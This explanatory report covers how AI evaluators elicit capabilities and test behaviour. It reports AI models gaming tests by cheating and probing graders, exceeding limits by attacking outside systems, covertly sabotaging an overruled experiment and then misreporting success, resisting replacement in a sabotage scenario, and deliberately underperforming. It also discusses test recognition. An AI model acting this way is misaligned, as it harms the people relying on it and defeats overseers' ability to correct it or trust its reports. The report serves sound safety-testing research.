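Many of the methods that bring out a model's best performance also give it more chances to cheat. If a model attempts to cheat in 14.1% of runs, and runs are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of ten runs will include an attempt. A single successful attempt can inflate a best-of-ten score. Repeated feedback on whether an answer is correct can also help an agent work out the hidden answer by trial and error.

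Tools have a similar effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models web search and other tools on 23 public hacking challenges from Cybench. The models passed 41.5% of the runs, but only 26.1% without signs of cheating. They passed the other 15.4% with signs of cheating, far above the 0.3% that CAISI had found in its own Cybench transcripts. Kouremetis used newer models than CAISI and gave them dedicated search tools. His basic prompt also didn't forbid looking up solutions, so some of what he counted as cheating broke no stated rule.

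He then added warnings. The strictest listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, and with it the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, which a ban on browsing wouldn't stop.

Pressure to succeed may also lead a model to cheat. METR (2026) believes that the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often this happens. The persistence that helped the agent in the poetry experiment may turn into cheating when a task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task by mistake, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

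Testers could avoid some of this by cutting off internet access, but CAISI notes that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Full access can also put other people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, agents in a hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters off took sustained action against real people and organisations. That month, about 700 OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face over six days. A review by METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages about how to get past a common hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

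### How should testers score a run that cheated?

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 legitimately, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. The table shows its score under four ways of treating the 20 cheating runs. It also gives METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Score in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Likely error |
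|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Count them as successes | 60% | Over 270 hours | Too high, unless the exploit shows the skill under test |
| Discard them | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve |
| Close the loophole and run again | Between 40% and 60% | Not reported | Small, if no other loophole remains |

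METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest was far outside the range its tasks can measure, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's evidence.

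Marking a cheating run as a failure is reasonable in a product comparison, because customers don't want that behaviour. In a test for danger, it has the same problem as scoring a refusal as zero, because the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic's reruns on BrowseComp show that a model that used leaked answers can sometimes solve the same questions without them. With the leaks removed, Opus 4.6 got eight of its 11 questions right, and Sonnet 4.6 got five of 11.

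When testers can close the loophole, the best option is therefore to close it and run the task again. When they can't, they should report a range, as with unexplained failures, by counting the cheating attempts first as failures and then as successes. In the example, that range is 40% to 60%.

### When is the exploit itself a dangerous skill?

NIST argues that a test becomes invalid when a solution violates what the evaluator meant to measure, even if the model didn't know it was breaking a rule. An exploit that is worthless as evidence of one ability can therefore be strong evidence of another.

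Finding a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge shows very little hacking skill, because real targets don't usually have one. Crashing a server with a generic attack doesn't show that a model can exploit a particular flaw, but it could still harm people who depend on the server. A model that breaks out of its test environment or into the evaluator's own systems has done some real hacking, often against a target that nobody deliberately made easy. Scoring that run as zero because the model ignored the assigned task would hide the test's most important result.

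Whether a memorised answer should count depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Recalling the fix for an old bug shows little about whether a model can repair new software, but recalling working attack code for a flaw that many companies haven't patched can help an attacker immediately, even if the model couldn't have written the code itself.

Testers can handle these cases by recording the exploit separately from the task score and asking which step in the threat model it would help with. They then need to check how much of the success came from the test setup. An agent that reaches the grading system because somebody left a password in a file has shown less capability than one that finds an unknown flaw. A tester who has only the final score can't tell which happened.

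## Do these skills carry over to tests of how models behave?

Testers can reuse most of these skills, but they have to stop trying to maximise a score. In a capability test, a tester who tries ten prompts can reasonably keep the one that worked. A behavioural test is meant to measure what a model would do in realistic use and how often, which a tester can't learn by keeping only the prompt that produced the worst conduct.

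### Possible and likely behaviour

A prompt that makes a model behave badly shows that the behavior is possible. How likely that behavior is depends on how often similar conditions arise in real use.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) said openly in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* which of the two they had shown. They looked for failures by writing simulated workplaces and revising them until something went wrong. In one, an AI agent at a fictional research project had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the lead asked direct questions.

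The team then ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. One other model interfered covertly once, and the remaining ten never did. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of covert interference is about 34% to 74%, and a model that never interfered covertly could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank the models.

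They had also developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would provoke it. That doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 never acted covertly, although it interfered openly in eight runs.

### One scenario in five wordings

Suppose testers want to know whether an office agent will sabotage the model about to replace it. They write five versions of the scenario, each adding one detail to the previous one, and run each version 100 times.

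| Version | Detail added | Runs with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent does routine work and can reach a manager | 0% |
| 2 | An email says that another model will replace the agent on Friday | 1% |
| 3 | The manager is away and nobody else is available | 4% |
| 4 | The instructions tell the agent to act on its own judgement | 15% |
| 5 | The instructions say that the agent's goal matters more than anything else | 40% |

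The testers can conclude that the sabotage is possible and that the last detail matters, since it raises the sabotage rate by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 37). They can't conclude that the email in version 2 had any effect, because one run in 100 could easily be chance. They should also be careful about what version 5 measures, because a model that puts its goal above everything else in that version is partly following instructions.

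The average of the five rates is 12%, but that figure means very little. Without version 5 it would be 5%, and with a few more versions like version 5 it would be much higher. To estimate how often the sabotage would happen in real use, the testers have to weight each rate *r* by the share *w* of real sessions that resemble that version:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₅*r*₅

If the shares are 99%, 0.9%, 0.09%, 0.009% and 0.001%, *R* is about 140 cases per million sessions. Version 2 accounts for 90 of them and version 5 for only four, because version 2 is so much more common.

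The largest uncertainty comes from version 1. Zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which would add almost 30,000 cases per million sessions. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs of version 1 with no sabotage. Testers looking for failures naturally concentrate on version 5, but an estimate of risk in ordinary use depends mostly on version 1. That estimate also requires knowing each version's share of sessions, and outside testers rarely have the usage records to work this out.

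Published results show the same sensitivity to wording, though the effect is usually smaller. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit changed the share of permissive responses by 6.8 percentage points across 3,600 trials.

### How Petri and Bloom create scenarios

Writing and running many versions by hand is slow, so testers increasingly have language models do it. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. A tester writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the output of any tool that the tested model calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense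 of accuracy). In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

In one of these studies, Anthropic put models to work in fictional companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing and measured whether the models tried to report it without permission. Anthropic then removed one detail of the scenario at a time. GPT-5's average score was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell below 0.05 when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act independently. Some models also tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

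Petri is meant for finding unexpected behaviour. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

- Understanding: a model reads the tester's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
- Ideation: it writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
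- Rollout: it plays the user and the tools while the tested model responds.
- Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more. To validate this figure, the team planted behaviours in models, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden abilities behind passwords. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

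The planted traits also showed that behavioural tests can under-elicit. One trait was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the models with and without this trait differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was almost absent.

Changing how much the model running the test reasoned also reordered several of the tested models on a measure of bias towards themselves. Scenarios that sometimes produced a behaviour gave much less stable scores than those that nearly always or nearly never did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to publish the full configuration with every Bloom result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour at all, a number it calls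 "largely arbitrary". Petri's scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

### How well do AI judges agree with people?

To check Bloom's judge, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Scores from Anthropic's Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores. The team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models do better than other judges.

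The published check for Petri is narrower and doesn't validate its judges' scores for concerning behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts to test how well judges detected a model saying that it was being tested. A judge that scored only this quality matched the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality at once.

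Other behavioural benchmarks report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, the AI judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the judges agreed with two human annotators at κ = 0.71 and 0.81, and the annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.68. AI judges can therefore be about as consistent as people on these tasks, but both do worse on some material. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with research misconduct, using requests framed in five ways. People checked 1,000 of the responses, and agreement was lowest when the framing was covert.

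High agreement can also hide a serious error when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. The judge is right about 98% of the time, but it flags about 2.9% of runs, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of those flags are false alarms. A small validation set that deliberately includes many bad transcripts won't reveal this problem, so people need to read the flagged runs.

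Judges also have known biases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt, a preference for long answers, and a preference for the judge's own output. Anthropic used judges from three companies for its Petri 2.0 results, which should reduce the last of these.

### What else carries over

Statistics and transcript reading carry over almost unchanged. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity for misconduct because the new scenarios buried it among ordinary material, so the drop was not clear evidence of better behaviour. A score of zero in a behavioural test can therefore be as uninformative as a zero from a broken hacking task, and testers have to check that the model noticed the opportunity.

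Harness building carries over too, but it becomes harder because a model may behave differently if the simulated company in the test is obviously artificial. Developers can still measure hacking skill on a network that is obviously artificial.

Some elicitation methods would spoil a behavioural test. Refusals are part of the behaviour the test measures, so testers can't use a helpful-only version of the model. They need the version the developer plans to release, with the instructions and scaffold that customers will get.

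Keeping the worst of many attempts has a similar drawback. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two ways of using extra computing in a Petri audit. One gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation, and the other used the computing to improve each of the auditor's messages. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than an ordinary audit, but it was much less realistic than the audits with improved messages. A tester looking for faults to fix might still choose the many branches, but one who wants to know how the model behaves in use should choose the more realistic method.

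### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake. Testers then learn less about how it behaves in real use, and they may not know whether the test makes its behaviour look better or worse than it is.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

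Recognising tests is an ability, so measuring it raises the usual elicitation problems. Using the same questions for every model lowered the measured score by up to 0.08, so the team chose the best questions for each model instead. The result also depended on which model had written the real transcripts.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on awareness in actual tests, because the researchers asked the models directly and many of the test transcripts were short exam-style questions, which are easy to recognise. The share of runs in which a model says unprompted that it is being tested gives a lower limit, since a model may notice and not mention it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this share rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment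 assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers at Anthropic measure realism by showing a model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which is real. The "realism win rate" is how often the model picks the audit, so it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri audits scored 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

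*Measuring eval awareness* found that this measure depends partly on order, because audits looked more realistic to the judge when they came second in a pair. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Testers can at least show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results.

It is harder to establish how much recognition changes behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are far too few to show a difference between the two groups.

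### How testers allow for recognition

The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a filter that prompts the auditor to rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised the scenarios. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Some clues have to stay because the scenario depends on them. For example, testing how a model uses unusual authority requires giving it that authority.

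Testers can also run the model in its real scaffold, so that it sees the same instructions and tool descriptions as in normal use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a Petri add-on that does this. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, on coding scenarios, the add-on raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

In their other method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. This raised the win rate to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5, all well below 50%. The more realistic audits also drifted further from the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially for GPT-5.5.

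More realistic audits raised scores for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered them in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the cruder audits made the harm obvious, but more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's earlier score came largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, under extreme conditions that the realistic audits left out. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that with Gram, a similar tool for Google's Gemini agents, more realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misconduct together reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. In all these cases, the scenario changed along with the model's chance of recognising it as a test, so the results don't isolate the effect of recognition. They do rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour.

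Another approach is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. Models classify these conversations as tests about as rarely as they do ordinary traffic. This works for testing common behaviour, but real conversations seldom offer a chance for serious sabotage, so testers still need invented scenarios to test for it. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also weaken its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

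None of these methods removes the problem, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of awareness beside every safety result.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s, several research groups tried to teach apes human language. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought Nim was forming sentences. He later studied the video recordings and concluded that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

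*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, risks repeating the mistakes of past research on ape language. The paper came from the UK AI Security Institute, which itself tests models for scheming. The paper's main complaints are that researchers attribute human traits to AI systems too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Ape researchers had similarly often assumed that they would know language when they saw it.

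Some evidence from Petri supports the critics. If a model reports a company for putting sugar in candy, its reports of real wrongdoing may not come from a considered wish to prevent harm. Researchers who build these audits also have doubts. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* calls audits for scheming "quite unconvincing" when the auditor has to invent the details of how an AI company uses its models.

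One reply is that many of these studies search for faults. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single clear violation refutes the claim without a control group. This is a good defence of publishing single cases, but a single case shows only that a behaviour is possible. Showing that models tend to scheme requires comparison conditions and rates.

Another reply is that a harmful act matters whatever its cause. Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data, which would have misled the research team whether the cause was a goal, a story pattern or a misunderstanding. Lynch and colleagues point out that the cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because a model that doesn't recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and carries on. They judge the cause partly from the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately explain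 why it acted, so the critics' warning about human traits still applies there.

The complaint about anecdotes has been somewhat less justified since 2025. Anthropic's study of whistleblowing removed details one at a time, Bloom compares models with and without a planted trait, and Lynch and colleagues published rates, confidence intervals and all 240 transcripts of the sabotage scenario. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, so it is harder to excuse a study that reports one striking transcript and no control condition.

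### What now depends on these tests

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It says it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in 2026 so that others would see the results as neutral.

Behavioural tests can also stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety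 tests* (2026).

The gap between possible and likely behavior is probably smaller for faults like these than for sabotage in a fictional company. OpenAI meant the model for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and a coding agent could exceed its instructions in almost any long session. Even a low rate of these faults would affect many users.

A developer can try to train such a fault away and test again. The second test needs new scenarios, ideally written by people who had no part in the training, because the model may have learned only to recognise the old ones.

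## How can testers show that elicitation was good enough?

A low score on a dangerous-capability test supports releasing a model only if nobody else is likely to get a much higher score from it, and testers can't prove that. Under the more modest standard in METR's example protocol, published in March 2024, elicitation is good enough if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" improve the score on the test set.

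Testers still have to predict what other people would achieve. The table lists the evidence they can offer and what each kind would miss.

| Evidence | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| The score has stopped rising as the team works on it | Methods the team hasn't thought of |
| A second team fails to beat the first | Blind spots that both teams share |
| The same procedure gives the expected score for a familiar model | Problems specific to the new model |
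| The testers sign a statement that they know of no easy improvement | Anything the testers don't know |
| The score stays below the threshold after testers add a safety margin | A later gain larger than the margin |
| Nobody has done much better months after the release | Harm in the meantime, and improvements that people keep secret |

### Deciding when to stop

Testers can plot their best score so far against days of elicitation work, much as a capability curve plots score against tokens. If the score rises by 15 points in the first week and by one point over the next two, more work of the same kind is unlikely to raise it much. A different approach still might, as switching to Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

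Under METR's protocol, the computing budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour it requires. If an expert would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600 of computing.

The protocol also covers cases where the safety argument requires 95% confidence that the score is below a threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task. The testers must then either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. METR asks for a correction for early stopping, because each new round is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, a 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of being wholly below it after one round, and about a 7% chance of being wholly below it at some point in five rounds.

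### The UK institute's checklist

A flat curve is convincing only if readers can see what the team tried. The UK AI Security Institute uses a checklist for elicitation experiments across all its areas of work. In it, the institute asks researchers to choose an appropriate baseline, decide what type of analysis they are doing, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage, and allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and those they test on.

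A weak baseline makes any new method look good. A pilot, a small trial before the main experiment, can reveal broken tools and show how much scores vary between runs, so researchers can work out how many runs they need.

Researchers report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. The institute's reasons are to avoid duplicated effort and improve its shared approach, but negative results also help readers judge a score. A reader who sees only the best of 20 prompts can't tell how much of that prompt's lead over the others may be luck.

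Under the rest of the checklist, researchers should fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could help. There is no clear point at which those techniques are exhausted, and the institute treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms. Completing the checklist shows that a team worked carefully, but another team could still elicit better performance.

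### Second teams and familiar models

METR (2024) recommends having a second team try to improve the score significantly after the first team has finished. The teams can also compare the fixable weaknesses they found to estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 and the other 15, with 12 in common. If they searched independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so they have missed about two. Teams with similar training tend to find the same weaknesses, so the number missed is probably higher. The second team should therefore have different skills, as Glazunov and Brand did when they retested models on Meta's hacking benchmark.

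METR suggests checking the elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which shows its full ability only when the prompt contains the password. If the model scores 60% with the password and the testers reach 54% without it, they have recovered most of the hidden ability. METR doesn't require this test. The result may overstate how well the procedure works, because locked abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones.

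*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes that the team testing for danger also run general benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Matching the best published scores would show that the team can at least build a good agent. The check is weaker for tasks on which developers train their models less.

Developers also compare a new model with one they have already judged safe enough to release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes this method. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. OpenAI used o3 for this comparison when it tested gpt-oss-120b. Weak elicitation can still distort the result, because a scaffold may suit one model better than the other.

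### How large should the safety margin be?

Testers also declare, in the statement METR asks them to sign, that the safety margin is large enough to cover gains from further elicitation, larger models or the passage of time. This gives outsiders a claim to check later, though it adds no data.

METR's protocol shows how much a modest gain can matter. It sorts tasks into levels, with tasks at each level taking people about four times as long as those at the level below. Testers add up the average success rates at all levels to get a total, *L*, and convert it into a horizon in hours:

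*H* = 4^*L* / 60

Suppose a model solves 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% of the tasks at the four easiest levels and none beyond. Then *L* is 2.8 and *H* is about 49 minutes. METR considered a model with a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If better elicitation later raises the success rate by 15 percentage points at each of two levels, *L* rises to 3.1 and *H* to about 74 minutes, so METR's judgment no longer covers the model.

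In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated a margin from past progress because it wanted to cover six months of new OpenAI models as well as the one it had tested. It resampled its data many times, estimated in each sample how fast OpenAI's time horizons had grown, and projected that growth forward. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR rounded this up generously to 20 hours and used that as its upper bound.

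METR also wants testers to compare such projections with what later happens. In March 2026, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This result shows that a fivefold margin can become too small for the industry's best model within months, though it doesn't refute the projection, which applied only to OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend.

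### What METR took on trust from OpenAI

METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's staff knew far more about the model, so METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

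METR assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them, but it ran some checks of its own. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In preliminary tests, the model did much worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's, with an estimated time horizon below one hour. These checks make it less likely that METR missed an easy improvement, but they wouldn't uncover a method that only OpenAI's staff know about.

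The assurances are still useful, because a developer that makes a specific public statement can be exposed if it is false. But "drastically" is vague, so OpenAI could know of a method that doubles the time horizon and reasonably think it doesn't qualify. A numerical question, such as whether any known method raises the score by more than 10 points, would leave less room for interpretation. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight.

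### How outsiders score company policies

Few outsiders get even this much access, so most have to judge companies by their written policies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies on whether the company gives reasons to believe its elicitation matches what attackers could do, and on how it allows for improvements made after training, including those made after the test.

| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Allowance for improvements after training |
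|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Most companies score lower in the second column. To get full marks there, a company might have to state a safety margin and justify it with forecasts based on past improvements. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

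The policies offer outsiders few ways to check the work. No company scored above 25% on third-party review of its test methods, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 75% reflects a detailed elicitation clause that the company has since dropped from its policy.

### Matching effort to the attacker

Whether elicitation was good enough also depends on whom the company is worried about. A novice may type questions into a chat window and have no way to spot a wrong answer. A skilled criminal can use public scaffolds, spend thousands of dollars on computing and discard failed attempts. A state could assign specialists to the work for months and, if it had stolen the weights, fine-tune the model on its own data. One model can therefore have three relevant scores, and a test that imitates the criminal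 will overstate what the novice could do with the model and understate what the state could do.

Redwood Research compares the testers' labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A test team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely lone terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. If such a team fails, a lone terrorist probably will too. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match everyone in machine-learning research. A well-funded state would also be hard to match, because it may employ better hackers than the developer does.

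### A trial with 153 novices

Testers can directly measure what novices manage to do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

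In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Leading models were already beating experts on written tests about laboratory protocols, but those tests measure what a model can do when an expert writes the question. The trial instead measured what a beginner could get from a model and then carry out by hand.

Poor elicitation caused part of the gap. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

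AI may still have helped people in the trial. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

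Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Skilled users might get much more from the same models, and the models are now more than a year old. A trial that takes eight weeks, plus months of preparation and analysis, is also too slow to repeat before every release.

Shorter trials can still compare one model with another. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models but not how much either one helped.

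### When can elicitation put a limit on risk?

Redwood Research's analysis implies several conditions for using a test score as an upper limit:

- The test tasks are similar to the dangerous task or include easier parts of it.
- The test team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for.
- The tools and methods available to attackers stay the same, or the developer tests again as they improve.
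- The developer keeps the weights secure, so that it can respond if a later test goes badly.
- The model isn't hiding its ability, or the testers' training would remove the habit.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet the fourth condition, so its original safety margin has to cover all future improvements in elicitation.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, and that task is in the test set, the training may never correct this. An unusually low score on that task could reveal that the model is holding back, but only if testers know roughly what score to expect. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, though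 it described its evidence as weak.

### When a model outgrows the tasks

Even excellent elicitation can't put an upper limit on the capability of a model that solves nearly every task. In November 2025, METR tested how far its task suite could reach by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This hypothetical agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR later expanded the suite, but its *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger version as "nearly saturated".

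Near that ceiling, the estimates become very uncertain. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but its 95% interval extended to 60 hours (*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, 2026). For Mythos Preview, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. If a model solves three of five such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

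The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A tester in this position can say that a model is at least very capable, which doesn't help a company that needs to show its model is below a threshold.

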